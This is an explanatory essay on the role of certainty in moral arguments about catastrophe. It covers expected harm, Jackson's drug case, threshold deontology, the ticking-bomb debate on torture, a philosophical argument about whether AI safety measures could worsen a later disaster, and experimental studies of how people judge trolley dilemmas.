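# Certainty in Moral Reasoning About Catastrophe: Thought Experiments, Demands for Proof and Expected Harm

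## What role does certainty play in arguments about catastrophe?

Moral arguments about catastrophe concern what people may or must do to prevent a very great harm, such as a war, an epidemic or the failure of a dam. They belong partly to ethics, the study of which acts are right, and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. These arguments depend heavily on how certain the harm is, and people appeal to certainty in two opposite ways.

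Some people justify a drastic act by assuming that disaster was certain without it. For example, a woman finds a toddler unconscious in a locked car on a hot day and smashes the window. When the owner complains, she answers that the child would have died. Other people refuse even a cheap precaution until someone proves that disaster is certain. A landlord hears that a tenant's boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide and refuses to pay for an inspection because nobody has proved there is a leak.

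Most people will side with the woman over the landlord, but she was no more certain than he was. For all she knew, a parent was on the way back with the keys. She was right to break the window because a fair chance of a child's death is far worse than some broken glass. The landlord never compared a possible death with the price of an inspection.

Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024) observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that many debates in ethics centre on thought experiments in which the person choosing has perfect information. In the trolley problem, one person will certainly die if Abe diverts a runaway trolley, and five will certainly die if he does not. This stipulated certainty, in which the author of the case fixes the outcome of each choice in advance, is useful because two people who disagree about what Abe should do cannot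 be disagreeing about the facts. However, someone may conclude from such cases that killing an innocent person is always wrong, and then have no idea what to think about an act that carries a minuscule chance of killing one.

### Credence and expected harm

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For example, someone who knows a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected harm is the same sum, counting only the harms.

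"Risk" can mean expected harm, a usage that Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), traces to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. If we measure the severity of an accident by the number of people it kills, its risk is the expected number of deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die comes to 0.001 expected deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die comes to half that, 0.0005. Anyone who simply minimises expected deaths must therefore prefer the second risk.

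Hansson thinks that a reasonable person could refuse, out of a special concern to avoid large disasters. He also worries about fairness. Exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death produces fewer expected deaths (0.9) than exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01 (1 in total), so the rule favours the near-certain death of one individual. These are good objections to counting deaths one by one, but they are weaker against expected-value reasoning in general. As Tarsney and colleagues explain, the formal theory does not require treating an outcome with twice the welfare as having twice the value. A person who regards fifty deaths in one accident as more than a hundred times as bad as a single death will reverse the ranking in the first example and still maximise expected value.

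An objection that is harder to answer is that probability and severity leave out some moral differences between acts. Hansson compares throwing a brick from a high building at somebody with throwing it without first checking whether anyone is below. The moral difference between the two acts involves intention and imposing risks on others, and it is not obvious how a probability calculation could express it.

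### The doctor and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard illustration of moral choice under uncertainty in 1991. In it, a doctor named Jill must choose among three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

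Tarsney and colleagues assign each outcome a utility, a number that is higher when there is stronger reason to bring the outcome about. A complete cure gets 100, a partial cure 90, and John's death minus 100. They treat the partial cure as certain if Jill chooses A, and assume that B and C are equally likely to be the complete cure.

| Choice | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
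|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 90) = 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × 100) = 0 |

Jill ought to prescribe drug A. The figures understate the harm that either of the other two drugs could do, since they make John's death only as bad as curing a rash is good. Even with these figures, Jill would need a credence above 0.95 that B was the cure for B to have a higher expected value than A. If John's death counted for minus 10,000, she would need a credence of just over 0.999. It is reasonable to insist on near-certainty before taking this gamble, because Jill could gain only 10 points over the safe drug and could lose a patient.

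Suppose now that B is the cure. In one sense, Jill ought to prescribe B, because a fully informed doctor would. Philosophers call this the fact-relative (or objective) "ought". In another sense, she ought to prescribe A, because it is the best choice given her evidence. This is the evidence-relative (or prospective) "ought". The case is striking because Jill ought to prescribe A even though she knows that it is not the best drug for John and that a fully informed doctor would not prescribe it.

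The case also refutes the rule that one should do whatever is most likely to be right in light of all the facts. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being right, and drug A has none. Yet Jill would deserve blame for prescribing B, even if she got lucky and John recovered. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field defines a "Jackson case" as one in which the agent ought to choose an option that she knows is less than the best, and any other choice would be unacceptably reckless.

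A person's beliefs can differ from what their evidence supports. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, a discussion in The Philosophers' Magazine of Derek Parfit's work on such distinctions, gives the example of a baby with a poisoned sweet. A man who doesn't know about the poison snatches the sweet to amuse himself. He acts wrongly relative to his beliefs, although he saves the baby's life. A kinder man notices a label that reads "poisonous to infants" but fails to conclude that the sweet is dangerous, so he lets the baby keep it. He has done nothing wrong relative to his beliefs, but he has acted wrongly relative to his evidence. The distinction matters a good deal in arguments about catastrophe because a person can feel sure, on very poor evidence, that a catastrophe is coming.

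*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a second case, taken from Parfit, which has the same structure as Jackson's but higher stakes. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, the rescuers don't know which, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns. With even odds, blocking either shaft means five expected deaths and blocking neither means one. The rescuers ought to block neither, although they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everybody.

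Kolodny and MacFarlane draw a paradox from this. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A. If the miners are in shaft B, they ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, but they ought not to block either. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by revising the logic of "if". Anyone who reasons from cases of stipulated certainty can also take a more practical warning from the paradox. Each conditional gives the correct verdict for a situation in which the facts are known, and a rescuer who combined those verdicts without knowing where the miners were would risk ten lives.

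Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would actually be best, whatever the evidence suggests. Mason (2013) reports in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* that Fred Feldman considered a case like Jackson's and insisted that the right drug is still the one that would do the most good. G. E. Moore, an earlier objectivist, allowed that people may be justified in saying they ought to do something so long as it is probably for the best. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this cannot help the rescuers, who are certain that blocking neither shaft is not for the best.

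They doubt Moore's suggestion in ordinary cases too. A driver approaching a blind junction on a country road may think it very likely that no car is coming, and so very likely that speeding through would be best, but she still ought to slow down. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, she would not need to, even if the odds and the ranking of outcomes stayed the same. She has to know how much worse the bad outcome is, and a ranking of certain outcomes does not show that.

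Objectivism does capture something about advice. If an engineer arrives who knows that the miners are in shaft A, she will tell the rescuers that they ought to block it, and she will be correcting their answer to the question they were already asking. But until she arrives, they have to act on the evidence they have. Mason concludes that morality itself requires people to take uncertainty into account when they rank their options. Even those who resist her use of "right" tend to agree about how people should act. On all the main readings Field surveys, a doctor who gambled on B or C would be reckless and open to moral criticism.

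### Rules against doing harm

So far the only question has been how good or bad the outcomes are, and for a consequentialist that is ultimately the only question. Consequentialists disagree about what is good, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, they all hold that the right choices are those that increase the good, directly or indirectly.

Many people believe that morality also contains constraints, which are rules against types of act, such as killing an innocent person, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Rawling's *Deontology* describes a case in which killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from killing many more. A consequentialist may have to say that the killing is required because it results in fewer killings overall, while someone who accepts the constraint will say that it is forbidden.

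Absolutism is the view that some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. One example is the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person (McNaughton and Rawling 2011, *Deontological ethics*). Another is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit (Huemer 2010, *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*). The usual objection is that absolutists must let a catastrophe happen when breaking a rule is the only way to stop it. Cook (2017) states this as an objection about catastrophes that only a violation could prevent, and would "certainly" prevent. Certainty is therefore stipulated in the objection itself, as it is in the best-known example, the ticking bomb, where torturing one prisoner is sure to save a city.

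### Three thresholds

Writers on these subjects use the word "threshold" for three different quantities that are easy to confuse. One example can show how they differ. A judge is trying a man for a murder that has enraged a city, and a deadly riot may follow if she acquits him.

Imagine first that the judge knows the man is innocent and that there will be a riot unless she convicts him. How many people would have to die in the riot before she could rightly convict? An absolutist like Anscombe says no number is enough. On the rival view, threshold deontology, the constraint against convicting an innocent person holds until breaking it would prevent enough harm. Tarsney and colleagues use a thousand lives as an illustrative threshold for the rule against killing. This harm threshold is an amount of harm, and probability plays no part in this version of the question because the judge knows all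 the relevant facts.

Real judges do not know who is innocent, so they have to ask how probable a defendant's innocence must be before convicting him is forbidden. Huemer calls this probability the risk threshold. If it were zero, no court could punish anyone, and if it were 100%, the rule against punishing the innocent would hardly ever apply. An absolutist has no use for a harm threshold, but like everyone else she needs a risk threshold somewhere between these extremes.

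The judge, or more likely the police, must also decide whether to close the streets around the courthouse on the day of the verdict. To do so, they must ask how probable a riot has to be to justify the precaution. This probability is the action threshold, and it depends on how the burden of the precaution compares with the harm it would avert. Hansson gives the example of engineers who suspect a serious defect in an aeroplane's engine but cannot confirm it. It is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was sound than to take off with one that fails. The precautionary principle, which governments wrote into the United Nations' Rio Declaration in 1992, has a similar basis. It permits measures against a danger to health or the environment when there are reasonable scientific grounds to suspect the danger but no conclusive evidence that it exists.

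The risk threshold and the action threshold can be far apart, though people perhaps confuse them because both are probabilities. The judge might consistently refuse to convict unless she is 99% sure of the man's guilt, while the police close the streets on a 5% chance of a riot. A shopkeeper who objects that nobody has proved there will be a riot is asking for the kind of proof that protects defendants, but a closed street does not do to him what a wrongful conviction does to a prisoner. His objection would be much stronger if the police planned to prevent the riot by locking up people who had done nothing yet. That precaution may itself break a moral constraint, so the police would have to consider how likely they were to imprison innocent people as well as how likely a riot was.

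## What can a case of certain catastrophe show?

The judge who is certain of both the defendant's innocence and the riot exists only in a thought experiment. Philosophers invent people in her position because a confident verdict about a simple case can serve as a moral anchor, a fixed point for judging harder cases. The best-known anchor in arguments about catastrophe is the ticking bomb. *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, quotes an early version that the philosopher Henry Shue published in 1978. In it, a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in the middle of Paris and would rather die than help anyone find it. Nobody can evacuate the city in time, and the device will go off unless the authorities torture him until he reveals where it is.

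Reasoning from a case like this has four steps.

1. Stipulate the catastrophe. The bomb will certainly explode unless the authorities torture the man, and torture will certainly prevent it.
2. Obtain a verdict. Most people say that the authorities may torture him.
3. Infer a principle, for example that the rule against torture gives way when enough lives are at stake.
4. Lower the probability. Ask whether the authorities may still torture him if they are only 90% sure that it will save the city, then 50%, then 10%, and note where the verdict changes.

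Real decisions depend on the probabilities, but people who use the ticking bomb in politics tend to leave them out. Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, describes how the argument usually runs. The listener admits that she would torture a man to save Manhattan, so she can no longer say that she would never torture anyone. She can only discuss how bad the consequences have to be, and terrorism then seems bad enough. Scheppele knows of only one writer, Charles Black in 1961, who used the case without endorsing torture in at least some circumstances. According to Hall (2023), in *Torture & Ticking Bombs*, the former British prime ministers Theresa May and Boris Johnson both appealed to such scenarios in evidence to a parliamentary committee.

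### From "never" to "sometimes"

A case of certain catastrophe can refute a claim that something is never permissible, because a single exception is enough, however far-fetched. Anyone who accepts the verdict about Paris has accepted an exception to the claim that torture is always wrong. McMahan concludes in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* that most people are not absolutists about torture, whatever they may say. He adds a real counterexample that involves no bomb, in which the journalist Christopher Hitchens arranged for professionals to waterboard him so that he could write about it. A strictly absolute ban has no exception for consent, so it implies that Hitchens and the people who did as he asked all acted wrongly.

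An absolutist can refuse to give the verdict. *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld, 2008) reports Ben Juratowitch's view that torture would be wrong even in a genuine ticking-bomb situation, because using pain to break a helpless person's will violates his humanity no matter what he has done. Other self-described absolutists, whom Mayerfeld also counts as absolutists, think only that torture is wrong in every case we can realistically imagine. If the Paris case is a fantasy, it does not contradict their view.

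The certain case also does not settle what to do when success is less than certain. Suppose three officials agree that they may torture a bomber if doing so is certain to save at least 1,000 lives. A bomb now threatens 100,000 people, but the officials do not know whether torture would stop it.

| Principle | Certain to work | 60% likely to work | 10% likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the lives by the probability, and torture if the result is at least 1,000 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
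| Torture only if it will probably work | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Torture only if it is certain to work | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The officials disagree about the uncertain cases because each relies on a different bridge principle, a further premise needed to apply a verdict about a case where catastrophe is certain to one where it is not. All three principles fit the verdict about Paris equally well, so that verdict gives no reason to prefer one of them. An official who thinks that a 10% chance is enough must defend multiplying harm by probability on other grounds.

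It is also easy to infer the wrong principle. McMahan thinks the size of the city has misled people into explaining the verdict by saying that one man's agony is a lesser evil than the destruction of a city. He imagines a captive who has ordered his subordinates, at a secret location, to torture one innocent person. McMahan believes it could be permissible to torture the captive to find out where they are, even if he had to suffer more than their victim would. In that case, the justification cannot be that torture prevents a greater harm. McMahan's explanation is that the captive is liable to torture because he is to blame for the fact that someone is going to suffer, and so it is fair that he should be the one.

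These explanations lead to different conclusions when the captive's guilt is in doubt. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved will treat a 20% chance of having the wrong man just like a 20% chance that the right man will say nothing. Someone who accepts McMahan's explanation has a special reason to worry about having the wrong man, because an innocent captive has done nothing to forfeit his right not to be tortured. Torturing him could be justified only as a lesser evil, which would require a much greater benefit.

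### How many lives are enough?

A person who concludes from the ticking bomb case that enough lives can override the rule against torture accepts threshold deontology. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), a response to an Israeli commission that had largely approved of the security service's interrogation methods. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore would not let anyone torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but he thinks torture is permissible, and perhaps obligatory, above the threshold.

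Threshold deontology differs from consequentialism because it requires the benefit to be far greater than the harm. McMahan notes that a consequentialist could approve of torturing an innocent person for 100 minutes to stop someone else from torturing another for 101. A threshold deontologist would reject this.

Alexander objects that the thresholds are arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an official may torture an innocent prisoner to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. The thousandth person's life is worth no more than anybody else's, yet the prisoner loses her protection once he is also in danger. It is hard to see how this number could come from whatever made torture wrong, such as the prisoner's dignity, and the threshold looks like a way to avoid the embarrassing conclusion that the official must let a city burn.

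Moore answers in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume that Heidi Hurd edited. He argues that on both sides of the threshold, we should follow the more stringent obligation. The obligation not to torture is more stringent than the obligation to rescue people until enough lives are at stake, and then the obligation to rescue becomes more stringent. The threshold is the point where this change happens, so the theorist does not have to add anything to the theory.

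Moore's answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc seems good to me, and ordinary obligations work in much the same way. A man who has promised to meet a friend at the station should break his promise if his daughter is badly hurt, but not if she has grazed her knee. Nobody can say exactly how serious the injury has to be, but we don't conclude from this that promises don't matter. Still, an official can't use Moore's answer to work out where the threshold for torture is, and a mistake about that is much worse than wrongly breaking a promise to meet a friend.

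Even an exact threshold would not settle uncertain cases. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, may an official torture someone for a 10% chance of saving 5,000 people? The number of lives at stake is above the threshold, but the expected number saved, 500, is below it. So threshold deontologists, too, need a bridge principle to get from certain cases to uncertain ones.

### What the ticking bomb leaves out

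Shue conceded in 1978 that he could not see how to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the one in Paris, but he warned against drawing conclusions from artificial cases. He withdrew the concession in *Torture in Dreamland* (Shue, 2006), arguing that the ticking-bomb case differs from reality in two ways. The first is idealization, which adds helpful features that real situations lack: the authorities have the right man, he quickly tells them the truth, and they never torture anybody again. The second is abstraction, which leaves out harmful features of real situations, such as the training, colleagues, superiors and legal cover that torturers need.

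Mayerfeld concentrates on the exaggerated certainty. He thinks torture would be gravely wrong unless the interrogators were fully certain that their captive had taken part in the attack and was withholding information they needed. By full certainty he means being as confident as he is that Helsinki is north of Athens. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is not enough for him, because courts that apply this standard still convict some innocent people. Interrogators trying to stop a bomb from going off could not meet even that lower standard, since they would have no time for a fair trial.

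Morality probably cannot require certainty about guilt. McMahan points out that we can never be certain that the target of defensive force is liable to it. A police officer who shoots an apparent gunman might be shooting an actor with a prop. If a small doubt about guilt always ruled out torture, we would need to explain why it did not also rule out killing in defence of others. McMahan concedes that torture generally carries a much greater risk of harming an innocent person, and the historical evidence supports Mayerfeld on this point.

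Mayerfeld writes that the long history of counter-terrorism contains not one verified report of torture in a true ticking-bomb situation. He cites the historian Darius Rejali, who studied the French army's use of torture in the Battle of Algiers, the episode that supporters of torture mention most often. Rejali estimates conservatively that the French tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the National Liberation Front, the movement they were fighting. He found no ordinary soldier who described stopping a bomb by timely interrogation. In Israel, a human rights group followed eight Palestinians whom the security forces had tortured. In five cases, the government replied that it had suspected the prisoner of involvement in an imminent attack. Prosecutors later charged four of the five, but none with planning a future attack.

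Success stories can mislead even when they are true. If a captive reveals where a bomb is, everyone learns that he was guilty and can easily imagine that the interrogators knew it beforehand. They may have been just as confident about other prisoners who turned out to know nothing. Sometimes the torture was also unnecessary. Supporters of torture often say that the Philippine police foiled a plot to blow up eleven airliners in 1995 by torturing a suspect, but Mayerfeld replies that the suspect talked after sixty-seven days and that the police had found the same plot on computer files when they arrested him.

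The legal scholar Oren Gross replies that catastrophic cases are rare but real. The best examples may be kidnappings rather than bombs. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of Uwe Steinhoff's book *On the Ethics of Torture* describes a case in which police tortured a kidnapper, learned where he had hidden a child, and saved the child's life. In a second case, a senior German police officer ordered his men to threaten a kidnapper with torture. The kidnapper told them where the boy was, but the boy was already dead. Neither case was a catastrophe on the scale of a bombed city, and Mayerfeld may still be right about counter-terrorism. But the two cases make it hard to believe that nobody will ever face such a choice.

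Frances Kamm has a different reply, which does not depend on whether the cases are real. She defends artificial cases on the ground that they isolate the factor that matters. McMahan gives the example of testing whether a person's intentions affect what he may do. We can imagine two people who make the same movements with the same results, one of whom intends a harm that the other merely foresees. We are unlikely to find such a pair in history, and if we did, our feelings about the people involved would interfere with our judgment. On this view, the Paris case can leave out bungled interrogations for the same reason that a physicist studying gravity can drop a feather in a vacuum. But the physicist has to account for air to predict where a feather will land outdoors, and we likewise have to account for bungling to judge a real interrogation.

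*Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* recommends that critics stop attacking the case and instead challenge its users to connect it with the real world. The post suggests that users could do this either by finding a real situation with all the stipulated features, which Mayerfeld thinks is practically impossible, or by using the verdict about the ideal case to support verdicts about less ideal ones. Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, argues only that torture is permissible in idealized cases, so he needs such a connection before his conclusion can apply to an actual prisoner.

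### Putting numbers in place of certainty

Replacing each stipulated certainty with a probability is the obvious way to make the connection. The figures in this table are illustrative, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities have the right person | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| He knows where the bomb is | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| There is no other way to find it | 0.5 | 0.28 |
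| He tells the truth in time | 0.3 | 0.084 |
| The authorities can use the information to stop the bomb | 0.8 | 0.067 |

In this case, torture has about a 7% chance of saving people who would otherwise die, even though four of the five conditions are each at least 50% likely. But if the bomb would kill a million people, torture still saves about 67,000 lives in expectation. An official with a threshold of 1,000 expected lives saved would approve torture whenever a bomb threatened more than about 15,000 people.

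More pessimistic figures change this less than one might expect. If the authorities did no better than the French in Algiers, at most one in sixteen of the people they tortured would be the right person. Replacing the table's 0.8 with this figure reduces the chance of success to about 0.5%, which is still more than 5,000 expected lives saved if the bomb would kill a million.

Low odds of success do not in general make defensive force wrong, either. In Steinhoff's example, a woman whose only weapon against a rapist is a sharp pencil may use it even though it will probably fail. But she knows who is attacking her. In the table, the official has a one in five chance of torturing someone who had nothing to do with the bomb, and at the rate in Algiers the chance would be at least fifteen in sixteen. An official who cares about liability should not hide that risk inside a single figure of 7%.

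The table also assumes that there is certainly a bomb. Scheppele observes that real interrogators usually have only vague information, so they are tempted to torture people to discover whether there is a threat. If the chance that the bomb exists is 1 in 100, the expected number of lives saved falls from 67,000 to about 670, which is below the official's threshold. He could raise the number above the threshold again by imagining a bomb fifty times as deadly.

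The legal philosopher David Luban made a similar point in 2005. A 1% chance of saving a thousand people is worth ten lives in expectation. Luban asked whether this means interrogators may torture up to nine people for a 1% chance of learning something vital. He expects the calculation to horrify his readers. Someone who reasons by expected value can reply that it leaves out a great deal, such as the severity of torture and its effects on everyone else, but cannot reply that 1% is too small to count.

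The objection therefore has to rest on the effects on everyone else. Shue calls torture an institution. A state that wants a competent interrogator on the day of the bomb must train and employ torturers beforehand, and they will torture at other times too. On policy, Luban asks how far we can trust officials and their lawyers to stay within whatever limits the politicians set. Hall thinks the limits would fail under pressure. If officials are convinced that an attack is coming and their prisoner reveals nothing, they will probably move on to the next most likely suspect.

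Suppose, again for illustration, that a genuine ticking bomb turns up once in fifty years and that torture has a 7% chance of stopping it. The state would have to maintain its torturers for roughly 740 years for each bomb they stopped. But if each bomb would kill a million people, the policy would save about 1,300 lives a year in expectation. A critic of torture therefore cannot rely on the long wait alone, and has to argue that the institution does more harm than this or that genuine cases are much rarer.

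Some evidence suggests that the harm can be very large. The CIA or its Egyptian partners tortured a prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who told them that Saddam Hussein had trained al-Qaeda to use weapons of mass destruction. The American government relied heavily on his statement when it argued for invading Iraq, and he later retracted it. Mayerfeld holds that this torture helped cause a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The war might well have happened anyway, so it would be unfair to count all of those deaths against torture. But even a small share of them would outweigh many years of the benefit in the example, and the ticking-bomb story includes no false confessions.

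Several of the philosophers who disagree about the thought experiment agree about the law. McMahan believes that torture is morally permissible in very rare cases, but that the law should ban it in all cases except consensual ones like that of Hitchens, because states have used torture almost entirely against innocent people and for unjust ends. He is inclined to think that even a justified torturer should at best be excused or given a light sentence. Gross also favours an absolute legal ban, and thinks an official who breaks it in a catastrophe should admit what she has done and let the public judge her. The Paris case leaves out the harms of legalisation, so neither of them can infer from "torture would be right in Paris" that the law should allow it.

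### A climber who is sure to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, start from a case of certain catastrophe and conclude that some efforts to make artificial intelligence safer may do more harm than good. In their example, a bystander is certain that a woman climbing a rock face will fall. When she is only four feet up, she asks him for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. He should refuse, because it is better for her to break an ankle now than to break her neck falling from higher up.

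The case parallels that of companies building stronger and stronger AI systems. Assume that a disaster, meaning at least 10,000 deaths, is bound to happen at some point, and that a stronger system will cause a worse one. On these assumptions, a safeguard that only postpones the disaster will make it worse. If all this is certain, the companies should not use the safeguard.

Cappelen and colleagues then relax the argument. They allow that a strong system might do less damage than a weak one, just as a falling climber might land softly, and that a safeguard might not delay the disaster. Their argument now requires only that we should expect safeguards to delay the disaster and stronger systems to do more damage. But they still assume that a disaster will happen, and that assumption remains in the version published in Philosophical Studies in 2025.

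A safeguard that delays a disaster but makes it deadlier can be a bad idea even if the later disaster isn't certain. Suppose that a disaster is certain to kill 10,000 people without the safeguard, and that any disaster with it will come later and kill a million. If the later disaster is also certain, the safeguard multiplies the expected deaths by a hundred. If the safeguard has an even chance of preventing disaster altogether, the expected deaths are 500,000, still far more than the 10,000 without it. The safeguard becomes worthwhile only when the chance of the later disaster falls below 1%. In general, it has to reduce the probability of disaster by a larger factor than it increases the damage.

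Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can keep improving at this rate. All safeguards depend at some point on fallible people and equipment, and the last few improvements before perfection are the hardest. A powerful system doesn't have to be close to perfect to cause enormous damage. These are reasons to expect a disaster eventually, but we can't infer from them when it will happen or how likely it is in the next ten years.

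The weaker assumption is that the world will be worse if the first disaster involves a more powerful system. A disaster might not end the development of AI the way the climber's first fall ends her climb. Suppose that without safeguards a disaster would happen every year for six years, killing 10,000 people in the first year, 20,000 in the second, and so on up to 60,000, for a total of 210,000 deaths. If safeguards prevented all of these disasters except those in the third and sixth years, the first disaster would be three times as deadly, but the total would fall to 90,000.

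Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which a terrorist is going to destroy a town and a city. We can do nothing about either, but we can save a village that he plans to attack first. Saving the village makes his first attack far bigger, and obviously we should still save it. They respond that we cannot be so sure of what will happen with AI, since a superintelligent system might take no more interest in us than we take in ants. This doubt is sensible, but it also weakens their own argument, because it reduces the harm we should expect from a later disaster.

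Cappelen and colleagues also argue that if it is right to refuse the chalk on one climb, it must be right on every climb. This is mistaken in the six-year example, because preventing the first-year disaster does not cause the third-year one, which would have happened anyway. The argument is stronger if an early disaster would frighten people into stopping, or if safeguards would speed up the development of dangerous systems. They suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner. That may be true, but it is a claim about investors that needs evidence.

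The type of safeguard also matters a good deal. Cappelen and colleagues admit that their objection to chalk may not apply to handles fixed to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page complained that it overlooks AI safety's central proposal, pausing development. A pause is more like asking the climber to come down. But this does not refute Cappelen and colleagues. Their premises support stopping at a low height, and they mention that a ban on some kinds of AI research might follow from their argument.

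In another article, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne make more modest use of the assumption of certain disaster. According to a commentary on it, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), they ask a decision-maker to assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then consider the different ways humanity might be saved. Nobody has to believe the assumption for this to be useful. A ship's officer can plan an evacuation by supposing that the ship is sinking, but she still needs to know how likely it is to sink before she orders anyone into the lifeboats.

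## Do people accept the certainty they are told to assume?

Psychologists who ask about runaway trolleys expect people to suppose that five people will die unless someone kills one, and to judge the act on that assumption. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do this. Across seven studies, the 968 participants relied on their own estimates of what would happen, even when the instructions stated the outcome explicitly. These estimates then influenced their moral judgments.

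That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the judgments as moral anchors. Suppose a woman says it would be wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Philosophers usually take her to object to using the man as a means, but she may doubt that a man's body can stop a trolley. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that a feature like intention may affect moral judgments partly by changing how likely the outcomes seem.

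### What people expect to happen

In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) gave each of 112 people one of two stories. In the car story, you are driving a truck near a cliff when a car carrying five people stops in front of you. You can swerve and kill a passer-by, or hit the car and send it over the edge. In the hostage story, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent companion off a cliff. Killing one person seemed morally better to 82% of those who read the car story and 47% of those who read the hostage story. Participants then estimated how likely each person was to live or die under each choice, and their average estimates were well below 100%.

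People might have invented these estimates after choosing, to justify their choice. Shou and Song tested this in a second experiment with 401 people. Some gave their estimates before choosing, and others had a third option in which nobody died. About nine in ten of those offered the third option took it, so they had no killing or refusal to justify, yet their estimates were much the same as everyone else's. So the estimates were probably not excuses, although disgust at an act could still have made people pessimistic about its results from the start.

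*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 84 people and 18 standard dilemmas, including the trolley problem (the "switch" case) and the footbridge. The table shows average estimates from both papers. The car and hostage figures are approximate because they come from Shou and Song's regression coefficients.

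| | Car | Hostage | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the five survive if you kill the one | 74% | 40% | 84% | 69% |
| Chance the five survive if you don't | 26% | 32% | 23% | 26% |
| Chance the one survives if you try to kill him | 20% | 14% | 20% | 14% |
| Chance the one survives if you don't | 62% | 40% | 78% | 87% |
| Expected lives saved by killing, on balance | about 2 | about 0 | about 2.5 | about 1.4 |
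| People who preferred killing | 73% | 41% | 55% | 24% |

In the switch case, for example, diverting the trolley raises the five people's chance of survival by 61 percentage points, an expected gain of about three lives. It lowers the one person's chance by 58 points, an expected loss of about 0.6 of a life, so the net gain is about 2.5 lives. According to the stories, the net gain should be four lives in every column.

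The hostage figures make sense because the five survive only if a gangster keeps his word, and people thought that obeying him would hardly improve the five's chances. Someone who believes this has almost no reason to push her companion off a cliff, even if she is a strict consequentialist. We can therefore infer very little from her refusal about whether she accepts a moral constraint against killing.

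Shou and Song think that probabilities explain only part of the pattern, because almost everyone who refused to kill still gave killing the higher expected value. This argument is weak because their formula, as printed, subtracts the five people's chance of surviving anyway from the value of doing nothing, when it should add it. The footbridge case is better evidence for the same conclusion. People expected pushing the man to save more lives than obeying the gangster would, but fewer approved of pushing him.

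Shou and colleagues also tried to make the certainty more convincing. They told about half of a new group of 272 people that the outcomes "will" happen, and told the rest that each had a "100% chance" of happening. The percentage raised support for diverting the trolley from 78% to 82%, and for pushing the man from 36% to 43%. Apparently people had not taken "will" to mean "certainly", though Shou and colleagues acknowledge that the number may also have encouraged them to calculate. But the two cases were still 39 points apart, and most people still would not push the man. Doubts about the story can explain some of the resistance to pushing him, but probably not most of it.

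### Stating the odds

If people will think about probabilities anyway, researchers can state them. In *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, Brand and Oaksford varied how likely a killing was to save five people. In one story, a hospital attendant can divert poisonous fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one, and the time since the leak suggests whether it is too late to save the five. The 225 participants found killing more permissible when it was more likely to save the five, even in the footbridge case.

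The exception was the trolley problem, where the only clue to the odds was the length of an old wire that carried the signal to the points. Verdicts changed only when Brand and Oaksford gave the odds as percentages, in a second experiment with 70 people. They suspect that participants did not believe the wire's length would make much difference.

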